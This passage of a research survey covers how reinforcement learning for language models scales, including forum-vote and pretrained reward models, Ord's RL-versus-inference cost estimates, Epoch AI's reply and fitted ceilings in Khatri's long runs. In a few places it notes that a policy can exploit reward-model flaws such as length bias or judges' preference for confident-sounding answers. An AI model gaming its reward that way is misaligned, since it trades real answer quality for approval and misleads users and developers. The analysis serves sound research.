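They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the curve partly reflects the benefit of more varied prompts. Another 300,000 comparisons on the same prompts might help much less.

The bigger gap is that Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy. They either picked the best answer or reweighted the sampled answers as an ideal RL algorithm would. So the formula hasn't been tested in the kind of training in which Wolf and colleagues' policies collapsed. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work.

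### Fifteen million forum votes

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula in which a reward model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rises with the logarithms of model size and dataset size. The coefficients are 0.007 for model size and 0.015 for dataset size, so multiplying the data by a given factor helped about twice as much as multiplying the parameters by the same factor. On a second dataset, of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fit.

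Human comparisons are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes instead. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, counted the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one, and trained reward models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. What more data bought depended on the test:

- Where the worse answer contained a planted error or wandered off the question, the loss fell steadily at every model size.
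- Where the answers were objectively right or wrong, as in maths and code, only the 72B model improved throughout. The 7B model got worse on some of the harder tests, including graduate-level science.
- Where the labels recorded somebody's taste, no model kept improving.

The training runs also show how length bias, the standard example of a flaw that a policy can exploit, changes with more data. Early on, the reward model agreed with 82% of the votes that favoured the longer answer but only 57% of those that favoured the shorter one. Agreement with votes for the shorter answer then rose with the logarithm of the data, while agreement with votes for the longer one stayed about level. In these runs, more data gradually corrected the model's early bias towards longer answers.

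Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference data, one of them starting from the forum-trained model, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Starting the reward model from the forum-trained one raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on their coding benchmark, from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing and from 61.2 to 66.2 on instruction following. The gains on maths and open question answering were smaller, at 2.3 and 1.1 points. The benchmarks are in-house and scored by an AI judge, and the comparison uses one pair of runs.

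Forum votes seem to help mainly when labels are scarce. Training the 72B reward model on forum votes first raised its accuracy on a coding test from 70.5% to 78.8% when it was then fine-tuned on 7,000 human comparisons. When it was fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 82.4%.

### Pretraining a reward model without labels

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models whose training starts without preference labels. The method, POLAR, trains a reward model to score two answers to the same prompt higher when they come from the same language model than when they come from different ones. A short second stage then uses human rankings to teach it which differences matter. During RL, the reward model scores each of the policy's answers by how close it is to a reference answer.

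In tests on models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining loss followed a power law in compute. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%. That loss measures how well the model tells sources apart, which isn't the same as judging quality. The better evidence comes from policies the team trained with PPO and tested on 20 benchmarks. With the 7B reward model, the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.4 to 56.3, and the average for Qwen2.5 32B rose from 64.5 to 70.5. With a 72B WorldPM reward model, the same two policies reached 49.6 and 67.2.

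That comparison isn't quite fair, because POLAR had a reference answer for every prompt during RL and WorldPM did not. Dou and colleagues separated the two effects on a third policy, InternLM3 8B, which averaged 56.5 before RL:

| Reward model | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers, no POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
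| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At both sizes, pretraining added more than the reference answers did, and the pretrained 1.8B model beat the ordinary 7B model. So compute spent on the reward model can improve the trained policy considerably. But one final score per run doesn't show whether the policy has a higher ceiling or is approaching the same ceiling faster. To find out, someone would have to keep training against both reward models until the scores stopped rising.

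Dou and colleagues also found that accuracy on preference tests poorly predicted results in RL. Their 1.8B and 7B reward models did about equally well on the tests, but Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly four points higher when trained with the larger one. Reward models that skipped the pretraining were also competitive on the tests but gave clearly worse results in RL. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges showed the same mismatch. Gains in a reward model's own accuracy should therefore be treated as weaker evidence than gains in the policy trained with it.

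### Reward models that reason before scoring

A conventional reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that can use extra compute when scoring. It writes principles for judging the question at hand, criticises the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Repeated runs produce different principles, and adding up the scores from eight runs gives a finer scale, from 8 to 80. A second model can filter out poor critiques.

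The choice of principles strongly affects accuracy. In a preliminary experiment on difficult chat comparisons, the 27B base model was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles the researchers had selected because they led to correct verdicts. The finished model kept improving as the team took more samples, and they report that extra sampling could improve accuracy more than using a larger model. These results all measure accuracy on reward-model benchmarks, which is the weaker kind of evidence.

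Aggarwal and colleagues tested reasoning reward models in the training of a policy. They took 16 answers per problem from the untrained policy, Qwen3 1.7B, and had a 120-billion-parameter model mark each one right or wrong. On 18,774 of these examples, they trained a 32B model to reason and then reproduce the mark. The policy then trained on 3,000 maths problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, without access to the reference answers. These were its average scores on five maths competitions:

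| Reward model | Size | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2 |
| Athene, direct score | 8B | 29.8 |
| Skywork, direct score | 8B | 36.0 |
| AceMath, direct score | 7B | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1, written judgement | 8B | 35.7 |
| Qwen3, written judgement | 1.7B | 38.8 |
| Qwen3, written judgement | 32B | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS, written judgement | 120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3, trained on the policy's answers | 32B | 43.4 |

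The 1.7B judge is the same model as the policy, yet it did better than reward models four or five times its size that score directly. This undercuts a premise of the argument for a fixed limit, that all of the reward model's information about good answers comes from the comparisons. A model that can work through a maths problem also uses information from pretraining that no labeller supplied. Written judgements alone weren't enough, because Llama 3.1 also wrote its judgements and the policy trained with it barely improved.

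Training the 32B judge on the policy's own answers added only 1.5 points compared with using the same model untrained, and the policy gained 6.6 points on one competition but lost 3.5 on another. Aggarwal and colleagues did find that judges trained on a different model's answers helped less, as one would expect if the damaging errors lie outside the training data. But they trained the judge before RL began, on answers from the starting policy. Those answers go out of date as the policy changes, and their method has no equivalent of the repeated relabelling in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

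The maths scores are based on correctness rather than preference, as is much of Hou and colleagues' reward data. The team also found gains on open-ended instructions, where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged which answers were better.

### Errors that the judges share

More comparisons reduce the effect of random disagreement between judges, but they don't remove an error that most judges make. If judges reliably prefer answers that sound confident, each new comparison reinforces the reward model's higher scores for those answers. With unlimited data, the model would reproduce the judges' preferences perfectly, including this error. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, "true reward" would then mean the judges' approval, and the formula would describe how fast approval grows.

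If a shared bias is unrelated to quality and has a third of quality's variance, each extra point of approval would bring only 0.75 points of quality, by the ratio that Gao and colleagues derived for noise. More data would push that figure towards 1 if the error were random noise in a reward model, but with a shared bias it stays at 0.75 however many comparisons the developer buys. The figure can fall much further if sounding confident is easier for the policy than being right.

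Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward models didn't improve on subjective tests because of judges' tastes. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting. Adjusting for those two features changed the test results substantially on crowdsourced votes and GPT-4 labels, but hardly at all on labels from trained annotators following guidelines. The adjustment revealed the 72B model's advantage over the 7B model on the human labels, but more training data still didn't help, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

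They also had the 72B reward model pick the best of 256 answers, and used AI judges to score its picks on two benchmarks. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is simply asked to choose the better output, the picks were best after the reward model had trained on 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, the picks kept improving until 10 million pairs.

These tests can't show which judge is wrong. Stack Exchange voters have their own tastes, and a reward model that learns from them to prefer short answers may be learning a local custom rather than what makes an answer good. A known answer can settle a disagreement about a maths problem, but creative writing has none. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective tasks now depends less on larger datasets than on better ways of collecting and modelling judgements.

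## The case that verification-based training keeps improving with compute, and what the gains cost

If the check is sound, verification-based training has no judge whose tastes the policy can exploit. Developers therefore have some reason to expect that more RL compute will keep improving answers, and several have published evidence that it does. They have mostly left out the figures needed to work out what each gain cost. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has reconstructed some of these costs from OpenAI's charts and concludes that developers will soon be unable to afford much more improvement of this kind.

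### From o1 to Grok 4

In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The announcement included two charts of accuracy on AIME problems, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces. One plots accuracy against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. Both have a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, and in both the points lie close to a straight line. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. Over that range of RL compute, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%.

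OpenAI extended the RL curve in its launch video for o3, the next model in the series. The new chart, for another version of AIME, covers o1's training over a thousandfold range of compute and o3's over a further tenfold. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI again gave no absolute amounts of compute, and Ord knows of no similar OpenAI training curve for any other benchmark.

DeepSeek's figures are easier to interpret. DeepSeek plots AIME accuracy against training steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained on checkable rewards alone. Accuracy rose fivefold over a run that took 100,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, less than 4% of the pretraining compute.

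xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, included a chart in which RL compute had grown to about the size of pretraining compute. This is good evidence that xAI expected RL to be worth the compute, but it doesn't show how performance scales, because the chart doesn't plot test scores against compute.

### Muse Spark and the runs of 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) makes the most explicit claim of steady growth. On the training problems for Muse Spark, a reasoning model Meta released in April 2026, pass@1 and pass@16 both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Accuracy also rose on held-out tasks, which matters more because a model can improve on its training problems partly by memorising them. Meta calls the held-out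 gains smooth and predictable, but claims log-linear growth only for the training problems.

Meta measured the run in steps and gave no compute figures. Compute may not rise in proportion to steps if answers change length. If answer length grew in proportion to the number of steps taken, total compute would grow with the square of the steps, and a tenfold increase in compute would bring only half the gain of a tenfold increase in steps. Muse Spark's answers did change length on some tests, including AIME. Meta penalised long thinking during training, and the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again.

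Meta reported that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, an August 2026 update (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Meta also mentioned more diverse training environments in the same sentence, so even with exact scores, nobody outside Meta could tell how much of the improvement came from compute.

Reflection AI, an American developer, has given much fuller figures for Beam, an open model it released in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), Reflection spent four weeks on RL with about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks from nearly a million training environments, and the company says scores were still climbing when the run ended. Browsing scores rose even during a phase with no browsing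 tasks, so some of the improvement carried over to other tasks.

Four weeks on that many chips is about 7 million GPU-hours, 70 times as many as DeepSeek's run used, and on newer hardware. The Vietnamese newspaper report *Xuất hiện mô hình AI 500 tỉ tham số*, from Thanh Niên, says Beam's pretraining took under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs of the same generation, which is at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. So Reflection seems to have used at least 1.7 times as much GPU time for RL as for pretraining. GPU time only roughly measures computation, because chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when generating answers than when pretraining.

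Beam's results suggest that RL can continue to improve a model even when it takes up most of the training budget, but not that a large RL run is enough to catch up with better models. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Beam ranks only tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. Without Beam's score before RL, we can't tell whether the run was inefficient or the base model was weak.

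The other recent statements offer less evidence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused RL on models intended for deployment for two weeks in August 2026, and that its largest planned frontier training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. OpenAI paused for safety reasons, so the pause isn't evidence of diminishing returns. On 10 November Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was improving during RL, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* points out that he gave no scores.

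### Why the scores of 2026 models don't isolate reinforcement learning

Even if 2026 models improved as developers spent more on RL, the RL may not have caused the improvement, because pretraining improved at the same time.

The clearest evidence is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. It reports log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal codebase, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8 for later models, with the decline accelerating steeply in 2026. If the logarithms are natural, 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, and 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, the kind of subject in which one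 might otherwise have credited such results entirely to reinforcement learning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. If he is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so the older comparisons are better evidence about RL than the newer ones.

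But the flat stretch may be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold more text on average, each one is harder to predict, and a better model could get the same score as an older one. Mowshowitz raises this possibility but doubts it, though he reports that Ord suspects an artefact.

Meta says its rebuilt pretraining matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A comparison of Meta's Muse Spark with Maverick therefore also includes a large pretraining gain.

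The UK's AI Security Institute finds that newer models gain more from extra inference compute than older ones, so the measured gap between them depends on how much compute each may use per task. To isolate the effect of RL, a developer would have to save copies of one model at intervals during an RL run and test them all with the same token budget. OpenAI's o1 chart comes closer to this than any comparison of released models.

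### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's argument begins with the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic axis, the RL slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% took two tenfold increases in inference compute, so it should take about four in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much.

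Matching the gain from a k-fold increase in inference compute takes a k²-fold increase in RL compute. Tripling inference compute gives about the same gain as increasing RL compute tenfold, and increasing inference compute tenfold gives the same gain as increasing RL compute a hundredfold.

Although the readings are rounded, "several thousand" is a fair reading of both charts for how many times more compute it takes to go from 20% to 80%. A straight line through Ord's two RL figures for o1 gives about 4,300. Ord presumes that the points lie on the middle of an S-curve, and if that curve runs from 0% to 100%, the same figures give about 11,000. The o3 chart gives about 7,400 with a straight line and 4,500 with an S-curve. Both charts come from one company and cover one kind of maths problem.

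Ord also checks the rule against released models. o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and OpenAI's charts show o1 needing about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench (repairing software) and GPQA Diamond. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure. The match is encouraging but isn't an independent test, and other changes between the models could have produced it.

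Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT-sized step in pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Earlier work suggests that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. Squaring that thousandfold figure gives a millionfold increase in RL compute. This is the least certain of Ord's figures because it combines two rough conversions from different settings, and he calls it an educated guess.

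### Why the early gains looked cheap

With an exchange rate this poor, it may seem odd that RL was such a success. Ord's explanation is that it started from almost nothing. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. A developer can then multiply it by ten and barely notice the difference in the total bill. The same tenfold increase later costs far more:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute multiplies by |
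|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 10 times | 5.5 |
| From 10 times to 100 times | 9.2 |

By Ord's rule, each row gives the same improvement as tripling inference compute. In the first row, which he uses to illustrate the move from o1 to o3, a company gets that improvement by spending about 9% more on training once, instead of tripling the cost of every answer. In the last row, it has to spend almost ten times as much on training.

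Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold, which had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by roughly a million. For Grok 4, he said, that would mean replacing each of the data centre's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity production. He thought one more tenfold increase might still produce a jump beyond GPT-5, but that RL scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

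### One bit of reward per answer

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord offers a reason why RL would need so much compute. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in verification-based training with a pass-or-fail reward, it generates a whole answer and learns only whether the answer passed, which is at most one bit of information. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for long chains of reasoning in the o1 era, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token.

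One bit is the most a pass-or-fail check can give, and it gives that much only if the model passes half the time. If $p$ is the chance of passing, the average information is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a pass/fail result is about 0.29 bits at a pass rate of 5%. It is zero at 0% or 100%, and GRPO learns nothing from groups of answers that all fail or all pass.

This explains why RL uses so much compute, but only partly why its curve has a shallow slope. If every bit took 10,000 times as much compute as in pretraining, the curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis without becoming any flatter. It would flatten if the compute needed per bit rose during training, which happens when answers get longer, since doubling their length halves the information per token. The curve could also flatten because each further bit is less useful, which counting bits can't measure.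 One bit about whether a proof works may be worth more to a developer than many bits about which synonym an author chose.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Ord's other line of evidence concerns a finished model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was its first reasoning model, and in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compares it with the model he assumes it started from, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He finds how Sonnet 3.7's score rises with the number of tokens, then reads off what it would score with as few tokens as the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's is the part of the gain that needs no extra inference. The rest comes from longer answers:

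| Benchmark | Gain at the same number of tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Ord was responding to an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that training and longer answers each contributed about half the benefit. They had compared the base model with Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off. Even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the base model, so part of the apparent training gain came from longer answers.

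The table is better evidence of who pays for the gains than of what caused them. Ord says the older model couldn't have made productive use of 30 times as many tokens and that RL taught Sonnet 3.7 to do so, which means the gains in the third column wouldn't have happened without RL. He thinks the distinction between gains from training and gains from longer answers matters because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers at every use. He also leaves open what happens when a developer gives an existing reasoning model ten times as much RL. Outsiders can't check this by comparing released models, because improvements from other sources would inflate the apparent RL gain.

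Ord concludes from both lines of evidence that compute will drive less AI progress than people expected, and that more of the progress will come from spending more on each answer. In his summary of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he writes that this "lengthens timelines", meaning that very capable AI should arrive later than forecasts based on steady scaling imply. His conclusion about timelines also depends on his belief that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's perplexity figures for 2026 suggest that pretraining has since sped up again, at least at that company. If so, his conclusion about timelines could be too pessimistic even if his estimate of RL costs is right.

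### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that more inference often seems more efficient than more RL when a model can already solve a task given enough inference, and that RL helps largely by letting models use longer answers. It disputes how large the penalty is and how long it lasts.

Epoch argues that the o1 chart is weak evidence for a factor of 10,000 because the compute axis has no numbers and the slopes are based on a handful of points. Training methods have probably improved as well. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and much of the later effort went into new domains. Epoch cites Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe as an example of what a better method can do. Its curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks.

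A change of that size would greatly lower Ord's estimate. If the slope of OpenAI's RL curve doubled while the inference curve stayed the same, the two would be equally steep, and a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000. Epoch acknowledges that Khatri's group worked at far smaller scales than OpenAI, so this calculation shows how sensitive Ord's estimate is to the slope but doesn't establish a better estimate. Epoch also infers that efficiency has probably improved since o3, but no published curve confirms this.

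Epoch estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of cheaper hardware, smaller models that imitate larger ones, and more concise reasoning. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate.

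Developers are now training models directly to be concise. Meta's thinking-time penalty is one example. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes another, Reflection's bet that customers will care how many tokens a finished task takes. Reflection estimates that Beam matches GLM 5.2, a rival open model, on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the inference compute, although its formula leaves out several real costs. RL can therefore reduce the inference compute an answer takes as well as increase it. Ord's comparison of one early reasoning model with its predecessor couldn't show that reduction.

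Falling prices help most with tasks that models can already do. The first model to do a new task may still produce very expensive answers, and forecasts of the most advanced capabilities depend on that initial price. Epoch warns that prices could start to fall more slowly, because very small models may never be good agents and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models that imitate larger ones.

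Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* corrects the way people count these costs by comparing them with the cost of human labour. If a model does a task that would take a person ten times as long, and uses ten times the compute, it is no more expensive relative to human labour. The total cost can therefore grow a great deal before AI loses its price advantage. Only the part of the increase that exceeds the rise in the human cost of the task counts against the optimists who disagree with Ord.

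Epoch notes that RL also makes possible some tasks that models couldn't do before with any amount of inference. These include many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a job AI systems can complete. For such tasks, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference. Ord's factor of 10,000 comes from problems where both help, so it leaves out these new abilities, which may be the main reason to spend money on RL. Epoch agrees with Ord that the new abilities still come with long answers and high costs.

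### Models that improve beyond their training budgets

In November 2026, Tillman (2026) drew a further distinction that made it harder to separate RL from inference. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, he asks whether a model can make good use of more inference compute per task than it ever used in training. He thinks that if an early reasoning model such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1 had never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens during RL, letting it write a million would have brought no further improvement. Some recent models do keep improving beyond the lengths used in training, which he calls "compute extrapolation".

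To keep a few unusually long training tasks from distorting the comparison, he defines a threshold $N$. Tasks that use more than $N$ of compute each must account for no more than 1% of all training compute. He then describes a model by two quantities:

- The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which more inference stops helping. It is a limit on useful spending per task, so it differs from the ceiling of a training setup. Tillman expects it to be extremely high or absent in many cases.
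- The slope compares the actual gain beyond $N$ with the gain that the curve below $N$ would predict. If the curve predicts a rise from 60% to 70% and the model reaches 65%, the slope is 0.5.

Compute extrapolation would let a model practise on shorter tasks and apply what it learned to longer ones, avoiding much of the compute that RL training would otherwise need. Without it, a model must practise with answers as long as those it will later use, so making the answers ten times longer means each training attempt takes about ten times as much compute, for the same single bit of reward. The model would still need compute to write long answers once trained, so compute extrapolation would weaken Ord's argument about training while supporting his claim that inference will matter more.

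Tillman believes developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to work best where a model can check its own progress, as in maths or cybersecurity. Measuring it requires knowing how a developer distributed compute across its training tasks, which outsiders rarely know. When they see a model improve with a very large budget, they can't tell whether it is extrapolating or was trained at that scale.

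### A price, and one that can change

Ord's charts show accuracy rising across the whole range of compute, and his factor of 10,000 describes how much RL compute a given rise takes compared with inference. OpenAI's charts can't show whether those lines would eventually flatten below 100%, because the answer depends on how the lines are fitted. Beam's scores were still rising after RL had apparently used more GPU time than pretraining, which is also evidence against a ceiling close to today's scale, though the only source is the developer.

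If further gains cost too much, the practical effect is the same as a ceiling. By Ord's estimate, a GPT-sized step through RL alone needs a millionfold increase in RL compute, which no developer can afford. If the RL curve were twice as steep, the step would need a thousandfold increase. For a developer that starts with equal spending on RL and pretraining, that would still multiply the total cost of training by about 500. A tenfold increase from the same starting point would multiply the total by only 5.5, and a company that expects to serve a model to millions of people might well pay that to avoid tripling the cost of every answer.

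## The case that verification-based training also levels off

Testing whether the nearly straight lines in OpenAI's charts would eventually flatten requires running a single recipe for a very long time and publishing the compute figures along with the scores. Khatri and colleagues did this in October 2025, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and their curves flatten well below 100%. Other researchers have proposed that this happens because a policy gets better by making its answers less varied, and stops improving when little variety is left.

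### A curve with a ceiling built in

Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had first fine-tuned on examples of worked reasoning. For RL, they took about 53,000 maths problems and held out 1,000 at random. In the standard setup, each training step used 48 problems with 16 answers to each, and a program checked the final answers, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and its score was the share of answers that were correct.

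To these scores they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the score after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, and $R_0$ is the score before RL. The fit supplies the other three numbers:

- $A$ is the ceiling.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. A lower value means faster progress.
- $B$ sets how steep the climb is around that midpoint.

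In this example, $A = 0.61$ is the ceiling the team fitted for its best recipe in the standard setup. The other values, $R_0 = 0.25$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}000$ and $B = 2$, are invented.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.322 | 0.430 | 0.538 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.609 |

Each of the first two doublings adds almost 11 points. Doubling from 8,000 to 16,000 hours raises the score only from 0.589 to 0.604, and the next doubling adds less than half a point. Well past the midpoint, each doubling divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about $2^B$, which is 4 here. With $B = 1$, the score would approach the same ceiling much more slowly, reaching 0.570 after 16,000 hours.

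The team's fit usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about one pass through the training problems. During that time the score climbs quickly, almost in a straight line, before settling into the S-shape.

### The 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps, in their longest run. They fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 hours, and scores from the second half closely followed the extended curve. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, fitting the curve to scores from the first 16,000 hours and checking the forecast up to 45,000.

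This test is less demanding than it sounds. The fitted values for the 8B run are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. By that curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. If it started at 0.25, the second 50,000 hours added about two points. So the test mostly checked whether a nearly flat curve would stay flat. The Scout test was only slightly harder, covering 90% to 98% of the eventual gain.

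Researchers usually fit pretraining curves with a power law, which here would be $R = A - D/C^B$, with $D$ a constant. When the team fitted one to the 8B run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become the same at high compute, so the power law's error came from the early part of the run. It gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

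The team searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which slightly favours the sigmoid because the fit could never have returned a perfect score. But the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside that range and hardly changed when they varied which part of the run they used, so the restriction probably didn't determine the result.

The ceiling was also measured on only one set of training problems. At 2,048 answers per step, 7,400 steps are enough to go through the 52,000 problems about 18 times, with an average of about 290 answers per problem. The team permanently dropped a problem once the model got it right 90% of the time, so the model must have attempted the harder ones even more often. After hundreds of attempts at every hard problem, a model may stop improving because it has little left to learn from them. The experiments can't distinguish this from a limit on the training method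 because they all use the same data.

### What raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found several changes that moved $A$:

| Change | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the final layer | 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 to 0.645 | 2,542 to 11,272 |
| 2,048 answers per step instead of 768 | 0.610 to 0.645 | 2,542 to 10,909 |
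| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.610 to 0.710 | 2,542 to 4,242 |

The precision change matters because the GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that update the policy run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update weights each token by the ratio of those probabilities, which lets small rounding errors distort what the policy learns.

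The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also had a large effect on the fitted ceiling. In GRPO and a popular variant called DAPO, a token in a successful answer drops out of the update once its probability has risen past a set limit. A newer loss, CISPO, keeps every token and caps the weight each one gets. Switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling by a wide margin. With DAPO, loosening the limit raised the ceiling up to a point, then lowered it.

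Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This is the largest effect in the table.

The midpoints show that longer answers and larger batches slow the climb, though both raise the ceiling. If both models start at 0.25, the fitted curves put the small-batch run at about 0.60 after 16,000 GPU-hours and the large-batch run at about 0.51. The large batch catches up only at around 40,000 hours. A developer who compared the two settings over 16,000 hours would pick the small batch because it was ahead, even though its ceiling is lower.

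Some evidence suggests that the larger batch also helps outside the training set. Smaller-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks early, even while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising. So the same run may plateau on one test long before it plateaus on another.

Other choices mainly changed the speed. These included how the loss is averaged over answers and tokens, how the advantages are scaled, and whether the reward penalizes long answers.

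To judge which differences are real, the team ran its standard recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way, and the team took 0.02 as the margin of error. The gains from precision and from Scout far exceed this margin, but the gains of 0.035 from longer answers and larger batches are less certain. When the team varied the number of answers per problem while keeping the total fixed, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, and the team described those curves as essentially unchanged.

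### Taking the recipe apart

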